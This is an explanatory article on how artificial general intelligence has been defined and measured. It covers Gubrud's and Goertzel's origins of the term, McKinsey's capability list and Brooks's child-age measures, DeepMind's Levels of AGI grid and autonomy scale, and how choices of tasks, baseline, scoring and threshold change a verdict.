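# Tests and progress measures for AGI: McKinsey's ladder, DeepMind's levels and the problem of deciding when a system is general

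## What an AGI test has to decide

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with roughly human breadth of ability. It could take on most of the intellectual tasks that people do, whereas a chess program can only play chess. Several companies have said publicly that they intend to build one. *AGI*, a short overview by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, describes AGI as a hypothetical system at or above human level across the vast majority of cognitive tasks, and warns that definitions vary between sources.

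No test for AGI is generally accepted. Researchers have proposed ladders of levels, single demanding tasks, batteries of cognitive tests, tests of learning and measures based on paid work, and two of these can lead to opposite conclusions about the same system. The question now matters in practice because OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that AGI may have arrived or be imminent with its model Astra, as Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*.

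### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term AGI is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a paper about war by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. Gubrud argued that people, more than materials or technology, limit how much a country can manufacture and how fast it can arm, and that a machine able to stand in for the human brain would remove that limit. He therefore defined AGI as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that are usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. Such systems had to be able to replace people at work such as running a mine, piloting an aircraft or planning a battle, but they did not have to copy the brain or be conscious.

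*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, quotes the definition without the words "industrial or military", which broadens it from factories and armies to operations of every kind.

The term then appeared a second time, independently. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious AI research under the provisional title "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. Goertzel (2011), in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls emailing friends for something better. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-wrote the DeepMind paper, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". (Goertzel dates this to "2002 or so"; Burnell and colleagues date it to 2001.) The editors learned of Gubrud's paper some years later. They had decided against "strong AI" partly because philosophers already used it for a different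 thesis, about whether a program that behaves as if it had a mind really has one.

In the opening chapter of *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), Pennachin and Goertzel contrasted AGI with "narrow AI", meaning programs that show intelligence in one specialised area such as chess or medical diagnosis. They wanted a system that could solve problems in any domain, in the sense that a human can, and that would probably also be especially efficient in some domains. It should combine its general and specialised abilities, learn from its surroundings and its teachers, and get better at novel kinds of problem with experience. Pennachin and Goertzel put much more weight on learning than Gubrud, who judged a system by the jobs it could take over. They also wrote of a program with "its own thoughts, worries, feelings", which Gubrud would have thought irrelevant, although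 elsewhere in the chapter they hold that intelligence is about what a system does, not how it does it.

Neither definition came with a test. The editors let contributors use their own ideas of intelligence, as long as they were clear about them. In the introduction to a later collection, Wang and Goertzel treated the precise definition of AGI as one of the questions the field was meant to answer.

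### Generality and performance

People use the word "general" for two different ideas. Generality is the range of tasks a system can do or learn to do. Performance is how well it does a given task, usually compared with humans.

A pocket calculator has very high performance and almost no generality. It divides eight-digit numbers faster and more reliably than any person, but it cannot write a sentence. The first large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word) could attempt a wide range of tasks but did most of them poorly. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) judged that the chatbots of September 2023 could match a typical skilled adult at short essays and simple programming, but did little better than an unskilled adult at most tasks, including mathematics and factual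 accuracy.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that those chatbots were AGI, because generality was what mattered and the chatbots could discuss or attempt almost anything. Morris and colleagues replied that a system that writes code but is not reliably correct is not yet general in a useful sense. The two sides mostly agreed about what the chatbots could do. They disagreed about whether AGI includes a minimum standard of performance, and further testing of the chatbots would not have settled that.

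Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance. That makes it possible to write the idea down. Performance here comes as a percentile, the share of a comparison group that scores lower: a system at the 90th percentile in translation outscores 90 of every 100 people tested. For a given set of tasks and a percentile *p*, let

G(*p*) = (tasks on which the system reaches percentile *p* or higher) ÷ (all tasks in the set).

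Suppose a test has 100 tasks, including arithmetic. A calculator reaches the 99th percentile on arithmetic alone, so G(99) = 0.01. G(10) is also 0.01, because the calculator can't reach even the 10th percentile on any other task. An early chatbot might reach the 10th percentile on 90 of the tasks and the 90th on almost none, which gives G(10) = 0.9 and G(90) close to zero. A system's measured generality therefore depends on the standard of performance and on the tasks in the set.

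Human intelligence is an imperfect standard for general intelligence because, as Pennachin and Goertzel remark, it is "not all that general". Most people estimate probabilities poorly in the abstract but far better when the same problem is put in a familiar social setting. Goertzel concedes that no real system can be totally general, so a test for AGI needs a threshold for generality.

### The four choices

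Anyone who builds an AGI test has to choose a set of tasks, a group of people to serve as the human baseline, a scoring rule that combines many results into one, and a threshold for passing. Existing definitions of AGI specify some of these and leave others open.

| Definition | Task set | Human baseline | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gubrud, 1997 | Industrial and military operations that need a human intelligence | The human brain | Usable in essentially any phase |
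| Legg, as Morris and colleagues describe his view | Cognitive tasks | What people can typically do | Able to do them |
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | Economically valuable work | "Humans" | Better at most of it |
| METR's working definition | Non-physical work, including projects lasting months | Experts | Automates the vast majority |

There is no column for the scoring rule because none of the four gives one.

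The task set includes both the items in a test and the wider range of tasks they represent. The items usually form a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method that can be used to test different systems. An example is 500 algebra problems with an answer key. Deciding what to leave out is often harder than deciding what to include. Physical work is the obvious candidate for exclusion, and Morris and colleagues do not require it. They also point out that a task set made up of paid work may miss abilities with no clear price, such as emotional intelligence.

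The choice of human baseline can greatly change a result. Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the skill in question, so its English writing is compared with that of people fluent in English. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. In most countries, a program that translates Finnish badly would beat nearly everyone in such a sample, because nearly everyone would score zero, but it might come last among working translators. Testers must also decide whether the people may use calculators, search engines or AI tools. Burnell and colleagues want the same conditions for people and machines.

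A scoring rule can average the results, count the tasks passed or take the worst result. Averaging lets a strength make up for a weakness, unlike taking the worst result. This matters because current AI systems tend to be far above people on some tasks and far below them on others. A system may solve graduate physics problems but misread a clock face. Burnell and colleagues report a separate percentile for each of ten mental faculties instead of a single total. A scoring rule may also account for the computing power used. Pennachin and Goertzel imagine an IQ test for computers on which one program scores 500 using 5,000 machines and another scores 100 using one. They call the first more intelligent and the second more efficiently intelligent, and a test's designers have to decide which to reward.

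Morris and colleagues decline to name a figure for the threshold. They expect that a system would have to pass a very high share of tasks, but probably not all of them, since people's abilities are uneven too and they still count as generally intelligent.

The following percentiles for a hypothetical system show how much these decisions matter. They rank the system against all adults and, separately, against adults who do the task regularly.

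| Task | Adults at large | Adults who do it regularly |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a report | 92 | 70 |
| Solving mathematics problems | 99 | 88 |
| Programming | 98 | 74 |
| Answering medical questions | 97 | 60 |
| Reading a floor plan | 55 | 30 |
| Learning unfamiliar software | 21 | 8 |

A "desk test" uses the top four tasks, compares the system with adults at large, takes the average and sets the threshold at 90. The system scores 96.5 and passes. A "broad test" uses all six tasks, compares it with regular practitioners, takes the lowest result and sets the threshold at 50. The system scores 8 and fails badly. (Averaging percentiles is crude statistics, but it keeps the arithmetic visible.)

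Changing one choice at a time shows which choices affect the outcome. If the desk test includes all six tasks, the average drops to 77, a fail. If it keeps the four tasks but compares the system with practitioners, the average drops to 73, also a fail. Using the lowest result instead of the average doesn't change the desk test's outcome, because the lowest is 92. The scoring rule does change the outcome of the broad test, where an average gives 55, which passes. The system is the same throughout, and one could defend either test's threshold as "human level".

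### What can distort a result

Even with the four choices settled, a score can be wrong because of how the testers ran the test. The best-known problem is contamination, which occurs when a system's training data includes test items or close copies of them. A model trained on a web page that contains a mathematics problem and its solution may reproduce the answer without being able to solve similar problems. Since developers train language models on much of the public internet, any published benchmark is at risk. The usual defence is a held-out test, whose items the testers keep private. They might write 200 new puzzles, run each model on them themselves, and publish only the scores. Burnell and colleagues ask for such tests, with an outside party to audit the tasks and the results. They consider existing benchmarks insufficient, partly because many of the good ones are fully public.

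A model also usually takes a test inside a harness, the software that supplies its memory, tools and instructions. A model that fails to add long columns of figures on its own may succeed with a calculator program. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, tools included, because that is what people will use and because the parts are becoming hard to separate. They admit that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

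The same system can also give very different results when it repeats a task, especially one with many steps, so a narrow pass on a single run is weak evidence.

### Measuring progress and certifying generality

A measure of progress shows whether systems are improving and by how much. Certification is a yes-or-no judgment of whether a system is general. These purposes place different demands on a test, so a test that is excellent for one can be useless for the other.

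If successive models score 30, 60 and 90 percent on a benchmark of 1,000 programming and mathematics problems, the benchmark measures progress well, because the problems stay the same and the scores separate each model from the last. But testers can't tell from the 90 percent score whether the newest model can follow a quarrel between two colleagues or pick up a new card game, because none of the problems involves either. Tasks that matter and stay comparable are enough to measure progress, but to certify that a system is general, testers also need reason to believe it would cope with the tasks they left out.

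Testers can use statistics to generalize from the tasks they tried to the ones they didn't, but only if they sample at random from a complete list of tasks. Suppose they draw 300 tasks this way and the system passes every one. A system with a true failure rate of 1 percent would do that only about 5 percent of the time (0.99 to the power of 300), so the testers could be fairly confident that the rate is below 1 percent. But Morris and colleagues think it is impossible to list everything that a sufficiently general intelligence could do.

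It is easier to show that a system is not an AGI at a given level. According to "Levels of AGI", this simply requires finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot do adequately. That is in tension with the paper's allowance that a system may fail a few tasks and still count. One failure can then rule a system out only if the task is ordinary enough for the failure to matter, and somebody has to judge that.

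*Levels of AGI* suggests deciding that a system is general with a "living benchmark", to which testers keep adding new tasks. Once a system passes most of the benchmark, including the new tasks, any failures that nobody has found should be too specialised to matter in practice. That may well be good enough for many purposes, but it relies on a judgement about what matters and doesn't demonstrate that the system is general. Changing the tasks also makes progress harder to measure, because one year's scores can't be compared with the next year's unless someone runs the old systems again.

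Burnell and colleagues write that even a system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties would need further scrutiny before anyone drew conclusions, because no practical sample of people is likely to capture everything that people can do.

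## McKinsey's capability list and child-age ladder

The management consultancy McKinsey has published two introductions to AGI for business leaders. In *An executive primer on artificial general intelligence*, Berruti, Nel and Whiteman (2020) list seven capabilities that an AGI would have to master. They also give four measures of progress, which compare machines with children aged two, four, six and eight. McKinsey's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* (2024) lists eight capabilities and omits the comparison with children. Neither text contains a numbered scale of AGI levels.

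The McKinsey Global Institute, the firm's research arm, has a separate method for estimating how much paid work machines could do. The method is meant for studying employment, but unlike either introduction, it grades capabilities against human performance.

### From seven capabilities to eight

| Capability | Primer, 2020 | Explainer, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | Part of "sensory perception" | Separate entry |
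| Hearing | Part of "sensory perception" | Separate entry |
| Fine motor skills | Taking keys out of a pocket | Braiding hair, performing surgery |
| Language | Full comprehension of books, articles and videos | The same |
| Problem solving | Noticing a dead light bulb and dealing with it | The same, plus learning from experience |
| Navigation | Finding a way around without human preparation | The same |
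| Creativity | Improving its own code | The same |
| Social and emotional engagement | Reading faces and tones of voice | The same |

The eighth capability comes from dividing sensory perception into seeing and hearing. The more important change is under problem solving, where the explainer adds that an AGI should learn from its surroundings and adapt to new situations without a person programming it to. The primer's list has no entry for learning, although the primer defines AGI as AI that is "as capable of learning intellectual tasks as humans are".

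The entries set very different standards. Almost anyone can take keys out of a pocket, but very few people could understand and improve the vast codebase behind an AI system. A typical adult would therefore pass on fine motor skills and fail on creativity. The capabilities also overlap. Changing a light bulb takes eyesight, navigation and fine motor skills as well as problem solving, so a robot that fails could be lacking any of the four.

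Both texts describe the capabilities largely through mistakes that machines made at the time, such as self-driving systems misreading a stop sign because of black tape stuck on it. Such examples date quickly, but in August 2026 McKinsey still had the 2024 explainer on its German recruitment site, which described AGI as "still decades away, at the very least".

The primer credits its four child-age measures to Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and co-founder of the robot maker iRobot. Its capability list may also draw on his work. In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence III, Hard Things Today*, Brooks also selected seven capabilities that AI lacked, and both his essay and the primer mention colour constancy (seeing a red object as red in any light) and common sense.

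### What Brooks wanted from the comparison with children

Brooks had held two of these goals since at least the mid-2000s, when Spinney's *Artificial Intelligence Marches Forward* reported them. They were the object recognition of a toddler and the manual dexterity of a six-year-old, and The Kurzweil Library's *The Future of Robotics* (2007) gives the same two. Brooks's essay *Steps Toward Super Intelligence IV, Things to Work on Now* gives all four, including the language of a four-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. Robohub's *Rodney Brooks on the future of robotics and AI* (2018) dates the essay to 15 July 2018.

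Brooks complained that AI researchers kept producing systems that performed impressively but had very little wider ability. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, did not know that it was playing a game or that people existed. Brooks repeats a remark that Lee was supported by a cup of coffee and AlphaGo by 200 engineers. We can safely assume that a person who plays Go that well can also find the room and sit down at the board, but we can't assume this of a program. Brooks calls this wider ability "competence" and wanted researchers to judge machines by it.

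Small children make a good comparison here because their abilities are ordinary and broad. Opening a cupboard is unremarkable, but a six-year-old can open nearly any cupboard, including one in a house they have never visited.

Brooks refused to turn the four goals into tests. He thought competitions led researchers to think alike and to put their effort into gaming the rules, and he pointed to Turing test contests, which had been won by simple chatbots. He gave no formal definition of the goals. A system would meet one if "generally informed people" judged that it did after spending a long time with both the system and children of the right age.

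Berruti and colleagues kept the ages and dropped most of this. Their primer calls the goals "simple ways to measure our progress" and gives a few lines of examples for each, and an executive could easily mistake them for a test that somebody has run. Brooks had already offered the goals as a way to tell whether the field was progressing. But his measure was the considered opinion of people who knew both the machine and the children, and the primer doesn't mention those people.

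### How the McKinsey Global Institute grades capabilities

Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Agents, robots, and us* that existing technology could in theory automate activities that take up about 57 percent of US work hours. They call any machine that does nonphysical work an "agent" and any machine that does physical work a "robot". Agents could cover 44 percent of all hours and robots 13 percent.

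McKinsey broke down about 800 occupations into roughly 2,000 activities, using databases from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics and O*NET, an American catalogue of occupations. For each activity, it determined which capabilities were needed and at what level of human performance. The capabilities are physical (such as mobility and fine motor skills), cognitive (such as natural language, logical reasoning, creativity and navigation), or social and emotional. McKinsey then compared the required levels with what technology has demonstrated, including in laboratories, and added up the hours.

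A nurse's week, with invented hours and grades, shows how the arithmetic works. Suppose an analyst grades the level each activity needs and the level the technology reaches as below the human median, at the median or in the top quartile (the best 25 percent of people). An activity counts as automatable only if the technology reaches the level needed.

| Activity | Hours | Deciding capability | Level needed | Level reached |
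|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing up patient records | 7 | Natural language | Median | Top quartile |
| Ordering supplies | 2 | Logical reasoning | Below median | Median |
| Fetching equipment | 3 | Mobility | Below median | Below median |
| Washing patients, dressing wounds, placing drips | 20 | Fine motor skills | Top quartile | Below median |
| Reassuring patients | 8 | Social and emotional | Median | Below median |

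Technology reaches the required level for the first three activities, which take 12 of the 40 hours, so 30 percent of the job could be automated. Agents would cover nine of those hours and robots three. In McKinsey's actual estimate, registered nursing is also among the occupations in which people would still do most of the work. Workers in that group spend about half of their hours on physical activity that current technology can't replicate.

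The result depends heavily on a few grades. If robots reached the top quartile in fine motor skills, the automatable share of the nurse's job would rise from 30 to 80 percent. If the analyst decided instead that reassuring patients takes only below-median social skill, the figure would rise to 50 percent without any change in the technology. The published estimate of 57 percent has the same kind of uncertainty. It comes from the later of two scenarios built on expert estimates, and the earlier scenario gives 65 percent.

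The method also infers what an activity requires from how people do it now, which can mislead because machines often do a job differently. Washing dishes by hand takes a careful grip and good eyesight, but a dishwasher has neither. An analyst who rated dishwashing by the capabilities people use for it might conclude that nobody could automate it.

Earlier McKinsey studies examined activities one at a time. Yee and colleagues also examined how AI could transform whole workflows and change workers' skills. Their new Skill Change Index measures how much automation could affect each skill in use today. They expect automation to disrupt accounting and coding the most and negotiation and coaching the least. The European edition of the McKinsey Global Institute's *Agents, robots, and us* divides work hours in ten countries in the same way. The older analysis of individual activities is more useful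 for tracking AGI, because the new index measures possible effects on people's skills and adds no information about what machines can do.

Even the older part doesn't measure how far away AGI is. The 57 percent is a share of hours, so a common, easy activity counts for far more than a rare, difficult one, and the estimate leaves out everything people do outside paid work, which is more than half of their waking time. It also relies on experts' grades rather than on tests in which a machine attempts the tasks.

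### Where systems stand on the four rungs

**Object recognition at two.** A two-year-old can recognise a chair even if its legs are oddly shaped or it belongs to a doll, and can see that a rock would do as a seat. Brooks once showed a two-year-old girl a key she had never seen before and asked her what it was, and she answered with some scorn. He adds that a child who has seen a single drawing of a giraffe will recognise a toy one or a live one.

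By late 2025 AI systems could take in images, audio and video as well as text. Yee and colleagues also describe a new generation of robots that combine spatial perception with action, so they can work in unstructured surroundings and handle task variations they weren't explicitly trained on. These abilities are much closer to seeing a rock as a seat than labelling photographs is, but this is a general description of the field, not a comparison with toddlers. The giraffe example is harder to check because a model trained on much of the internet has already seen giraffes in many forms, so its success with a sketch could be due to contamination. Testers would have to invent an animal, show the model one drawing and ask it to pick out the same animal in other forms.

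**Language at four.** Most of Brooks's language examples concern live conversation. Four-year-olds take turns and notice interruptions. In a group, they can tell who is talking to whom without hearing a name. They follow whispering, singing and unfamiliar accents, remember what someone said several minutes ago, and can lie and try to control their voice to hide it. Users of smart speakers in 2018, by contrast, had to say the device's name at the start of every request.

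Machines now handle written language much better than a four-year-old. In 2020 the primer cited the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's view that machine translation had no understanding of context across several sentences. Yee and colleagues report that AI models can now match human performance in standardised high school and university exams in several subjects, and that agents are beginning to handle multi-step processes with customers. A system would struggle to do either without keeping track of context from one sentence to the next. But the exams don't test whether a system can understand speech in a noisy room with four people, so they are poor evidence on the skills Brooks had in mind.

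The primer had warned about this kind of evidence, citing AI's success in eighth-grade science tests as an example of how easily people mistake a narrow system for a human-level one. The warning has less force now that the same models can do much more than pass exams, but it still applies to any single result.

Brooks's standard for dexterity is a six-year-old, who can tie shoelaces, write legibly, eat with chopsticks and safely pick up a cat. Before touching an unfamiliar object, the child judges fairly reliably whether it will take one hand, two hands or both arms and the stomach. To meet Brooks's standard, a robot should manage such tasks in a new place, with objects it has never seen.

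This condition matters for judging demonstrations. In 2019 a robot hand running OpenAI's software solved a Rubik's Cube in under four minutes, and kept going when someone prodded it with a stuffed giraffe. Few six-year-olds could solve the cube, but the hand worked with one familiar object, so its success wasn't evidence that it could handle other tasks, such as fastening a coat.

Robots are still well short of this rung. According to Yee and colleagues, most physical work needs fine motor skills, dexterity and awareness of the surroundings that technology could not yet reproduce reliably in 2025. They say robots still have to master grasping delicate objects, and they name dexterity and mobility as the main obstacles for humanoid robots. Their assessment is now almost a year old, and they also saw major progress in the field.

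**Social understanding at eight.** By eight, children can explain what they believe and want, and understand that other people may believe and want something else. Psychologists test part of this with the false-belief task. A child and another person both see a toy elephant in box A. The other person leaves, and the experimenter moves the elephant to box B while the child watches. The experimenter asks the child where the other person will look for the elephant on returning. A child who understands false beliefs answers box A.

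A chatbot that correctly answers a written version of the task has shown less than the child has. Brooks notes that the literature on such tasks is vast, and a model may well have trained on much of it. The child must also keep track of who saw what, which the written version states outright.

Yee and colleagues judge that work drawing heavily on social and emotional skills mostly remains beyond AI. Their examples are a teacher reading a student's expression and a salesperson sensing that a client is losing interest. To do such work, agents would need to interpret intention and emotion. They also give a reason unrelated to ability, which is that customers, students and patients often prefer a human being. That preference could persist however much the machines improve. It is also unclear what score a machine should have to beat, since both McKinsey introductions acknowledge that people have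 trouble identifying emotions correctly.

### Whether machines develop in the order children do

Brooks asked for progress on all four goals at once, and never claimed that machines would reach them in order of the children's ages, two, four, six and eight. Berruti and colleagues thought machines might master the first three well enough for specific uses in the medium term, but they did not predict the order.

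The evidence is against a fixed order of development. If machines developed as children do, a system that could pass university exams would have learned to tie shoelaces long before. Yee and colleagues estimate that nonphysical work makes up 65 percent of US work hours and that agents could do about two-thirds of it (44 percentage points). They estimate that robots could do a little over a third of the physical work (13 points), which makes up the other 35 percent. Machines have progressed further with work that people learn at school and in offices than with much of what they learn as young children.

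Children and machines start with different advantages, which probably explains much of this. Brooks argues that animals evolved colour constancy and that it doesn't arise naturally from looking at pictures online. The primer gives a similar example of a newborn fawn, which stands within ten minutes. A language model has no such inheritance and no body. It can learn from an enormous written record, but no comparable record exists of physical sensations such as how a wet plate feels as it starts to slip. McKinsey's explainer suggests that robots working among people could collect such data. If they do, dexterity might improve faster than its position so far suggests.

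Some researchers would say that the order matters anyway. The primer describes embodied cognition, the hypothesis that robots will have to experience the physical world through a body like ours to develop mentally as we do. On this view, a system that skipped the early rungs would have gaps higher up, because it would have learned words like "heavy" and "fragile" without ever lifting anything. The exam results count against the strongest version of the hypothesis, since systems acquired a great deal of language ability without a body. A weaker version could still be true, in which the gaps appear in conversation about physical things or in judging what another person can see and reach.

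Each of the four measures tests a different ability, so they would not form a proper ladder even if every machine followed the children's order. A four-year-old can recognise objects as well as talk, but a system that reaches the language rung may not be able to see at all. Saying that a machine has "reached the age of four" is therefore close to meaningless. It would be more accurate to report four separate results, which in late 2025 would have shown written language far above a child's level and dexterity below it.

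### What the ladder lacks, and what it is good for

An AGI test needs test items, a scoring rule, a threshold and a human baseline. The child-age measures specify only the baseline, and only loosely, because children of the same age differ a great deal.

To test the first rung, testers might build 100 odd objects, 50 of which would hold a sitting person, and ask both two-year-olds and the system which ones they could sit on. The system would pass if it did at least as well as the median child. The objects would have to be new and stay private, and the testers would need a way to keep the children interested. This would be a reasonable test of recognising seats, but perhaps not of "the object recognition of a two-year-old", since a child that age can recognise many other things. Developers could also start training systems on odd furniture, which is the kind of gaming that put Brooks off tests.

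Relying on informed judges, as Brooks preferred, makes it harder to train a system for the test, but it also makes disagreements harder to settle because the judges have no fixed rule to apply. One judge might be impressed by how a robot handled a new kitchen, while another might give more weight to the glass it broke.

Reaching the top of the ladder would not establish that a system is an AGI. Brooks treats the four competences as necessary but not sufficient. He calls them "crucial" for a generally intelligent system, but says achieving all of them would be "just a small part of the way" to human-level intelligence. The ladder stops at age eight, and an eight-year-old can't do most jobs.

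This is less of a drawback for an executive than for a researcher. A company considering a robot or an AI service needs to know whether one missing ability will get in the way, and rarely needs to know whether the system is general. A warehouse that handles thousands of differently shaped goods depends mainly on the first and third rungs. A complaints department depends on the second and fourth, and a care home on all of them. The primer advises companies to develop their own framework for tracking advances relevant to their business, and the four rungs are a sensible starting point.

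Brooks's conditions would be more useful to such a company than the ages. A buyer can ask to watch the robot for a week instead of an hour, in a building it has never entered and with objects the buyer has brought. The primer also suggests making the task easier by simplifying the process or rearranging the space, which no AGI test would reward. A robot that can't cope with an ordinary kitchen may do well in one where every cupboard has the same handle.

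## DeepMind's levels and other multi-level scales

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed their levels in 2023 and presented them at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024. The levels form a true ladder, unlike McKinsey's child-age measures. Each level is a standard of performance relative to people, and a system moves up by meeting a higher standard on a wide range of tasks.

### The six principles

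Morris and colleagues reviewed nine earlier definitions of AGI or related ideas and drew six principles from their strengths and weaknesses. One is to judge a system by its capabilities and ignore the processes behind them. Scientists have no agreed method for determining whether a machine is conscious, so a definition that required consciousness could not be applied in practice. They also see no need for Gubrud's comparison with the human brain, because today's language models perform well without learning as people do.

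"Levels of AGI" argues that a definition of AGI should cover both generality and performance. The tasks used to judge a system should be cognitive, with physical skill counting as a bonus. They must include metacognitive tasks, which require a system to manage its own thinking, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. The paper treats learning as essential because no developer can prepare a system in advance for every use.

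A system should also count as an AGI if it can do the tasks, whether or not anyone deploys it. A program that could do a tax inspector's job would qualify even in a country that forbade its use. Testers should choose tasks that people value in real life, even if exam questions are easier to mark (the paper's term for this is "ecological validity"). Finally, a definition should describe the path to AGI instead of a single endpoint, which is why the paper uses levels.

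Rating a system by its potential can conflict with the aim of ecological validity. Morris and colleagues rate DALL-E 2, an image generator from 2022, as Expert, while conceding that it may be only Competent in practice because most users can't write prompts that get its best results. They keep the higher rating but also want benchmarks that approximate performance in real use, which would favour the lower one. They justify the higher rating on the grounds that DALL-E 2 makes better images than most people can draw, but by their own rule the comparison should be with people who can draw.

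### The grid of performance and generality

The grid's rows are levels of performance, and its two columns are degrees of generality. A narrow system handles a clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

| Level | Standard | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk |
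| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

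Mechanical Turk is an online marketplace where people do small jobs, so it covers a wide range of tasks, but humans supply the intelligence. SHRDLU was a program from around 1970 that followed typed instructions about toy blocks. AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence, and "Levels of AGI" rates it above the world's top scientists at this task. The paper calls a general system at Level 5 artificial superintelligence. All the placements are approximate, and Level 4 was originally named "Virtuoso".

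A general system's rating is the minimum level it reaches on most tasks. A Competent AGI would at least match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, but it could be Superhuman on a few.

The levels are unevenly spaced. In law, for instance, Level 1 (Emerging) covers nearly the whole range from someone who has never read a contract to a lawyer slightly below the median, so a system could improve greatly without leaving it.

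Percentiles of human performance can't rank systems that outperform everyone. A chess program slightly stronger than the world champion and one vastly stronger are both Level 5. Morris and colleagues also expect that a superintelligence might do things no person can, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals or communicating with animals. Everyone would score zero on such tasks, so comparing a system with people couldn't distinguish a modest success from a great one.

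### How many tasks are enough

To place a general system at a level on the grid, a tester needs a list of tasks and a rule for how many of them the system must perform at that level. Morris and colleagues leave the list to a wider group because they think choosing the tasks requires people from many organisations and disciplines. They also don't set an exact share of tasks, and their wording varies from "most" and "the majority" to "a very high percentage".

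The difference between a majority and a very high percentage can be worth two levels. Take a system at the 95th percentile of skilled adults on 60 percent of tasks and at the 20th percentile on the rest. As before, let G(*p*) be the share of tasks on which the system reaches percentile *p* or higher. Then

G(50) = G(90) = 0.6, and G(99) = 0.

If *s* is the share of tasks required, the system earns the highest level whose percentile *p* satisfies G(*p*) ≥ *s*.

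If the required share of tasks, *s*, is a bare majority, the system qualifies at the 90th percentile and is an Expert AGI (Level 3). If *s* is 0.8, it misses even the 50th percentile needed for Competent (Level 2), so it sits at Level 1 with the chatbots of 2023. Its rating skips Level 2, dropping from Level 3 to Level 1 once *s* passes 0.6.

The choice of *s* can even change which of two systems ranks higher. A system at the 60th percentile on every task is Competent for any value of *s*. It ranks below the uneven system under the majority rule and above it under the 80 percent rule. This matters in practice because current AI systems are uneven in this way.

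A system's level also depends on how testers divide up the tasks. Suppose the benchmark has ten tasks and the uneven system is strong on six, including programming. If the testers split programming into 11 tasks, one per language, the system is strong on 16 tasks out of 20. That is 80 percent, so it becomes an Expert AGI even under the stricter rule, although its abilities haven't changed.

Morris and colleagues also leave open whether some tasks should be compulsory. If learning a new skill were compulsory, a system at the 20th percentile on it would not reach Competent, however many other tasks it passed. That seems a sensible rule, given how much weight they put on learning. DeepMind's cognitive framework of 2026 avoids setting a share of tasks that a system must pass by reporting each mental faculty separately.

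### Where DeepMind and others place current systems

A 2025 revision of the levels paper, like the original, lists no system at any general level above Emerging. In *Do we already have AGI?*, the writer Benjamin Todd takes this as evidence that AI had still not reached Competent. The evidence is weak because the revised paper still dates its assessment to September 2023 and names models from that period.

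Todd reached the same verdict in early 2026, some months before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. He judged that models were superhuman at reading and recalling text, and expert at coding tasks of several hours and at scientific questions with known answers. But he thought almost anyone would do better than the models at projects longer than about two days, at visual navigation, and at dealing with people trying to cheat them. The models also learned poorly from long experience.

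Whether that profile falls short of Competent depends on how large a share of tasks it lacks. Todd doesn't count tasks, and someone could reach the opposite conclusion by listing enough kinds of reading, coding and mathematics to make up most of the tasks. His conclusion is more persuasive if AGI means a system that can do nearly everything people can, which is how he thinks most people use the term.

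DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, also seems to want AGI to handle a high share of tasks. Observer's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026) reports that in February 2026 he called AI's intelligence "jagged" because models that win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad also get elementary mathematics wrong. He said developers would have to fix this before AGI arrived. He also wanted better long-term planning and models that keep learning after release, and he put AGI five to eight years away.

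*Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that DeepMind was describing AGI as close when it opened the institute in September 2026. Shane Legg, who co-wrote the levels paper, still thought it premature to declare AGI on the basis of GPT-6 Astra. *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* report, adds that he gave a 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028. Neither Legg nor Hassabis names a level from the paper in these reports, so it is hard to tell whether they disagree about the pace of progress or about what counts as AGI.

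### Autonomy as a separate scale

Morris and colleagues rate autonomy separately from a system's level, which describes what the system can do. Their autonomy scale describes how much people let it do, from no AI to full independence.

| Autonomy level | Who does what | Example | AI that would probably make it workable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | The human does everything | Sketching with a pencil | None needed |
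| 1: Tool | The human controls the task and automates routine parts | Translating a sign with an app | Competent Narrow AI |
| 2: Consultant | AI does substantial work when asked | Summarising documents | Expert Narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
| 3: Collaborator | Human and AI work as equals | Training with a chess program | Expert Narrow AI or Competent AGI |
| 4: Expert | AI leads and the human guides or assists | Scientific discovery | Expert AGI |
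| 5: Agent | AI works on its own | Autonomous personal assistant | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence |

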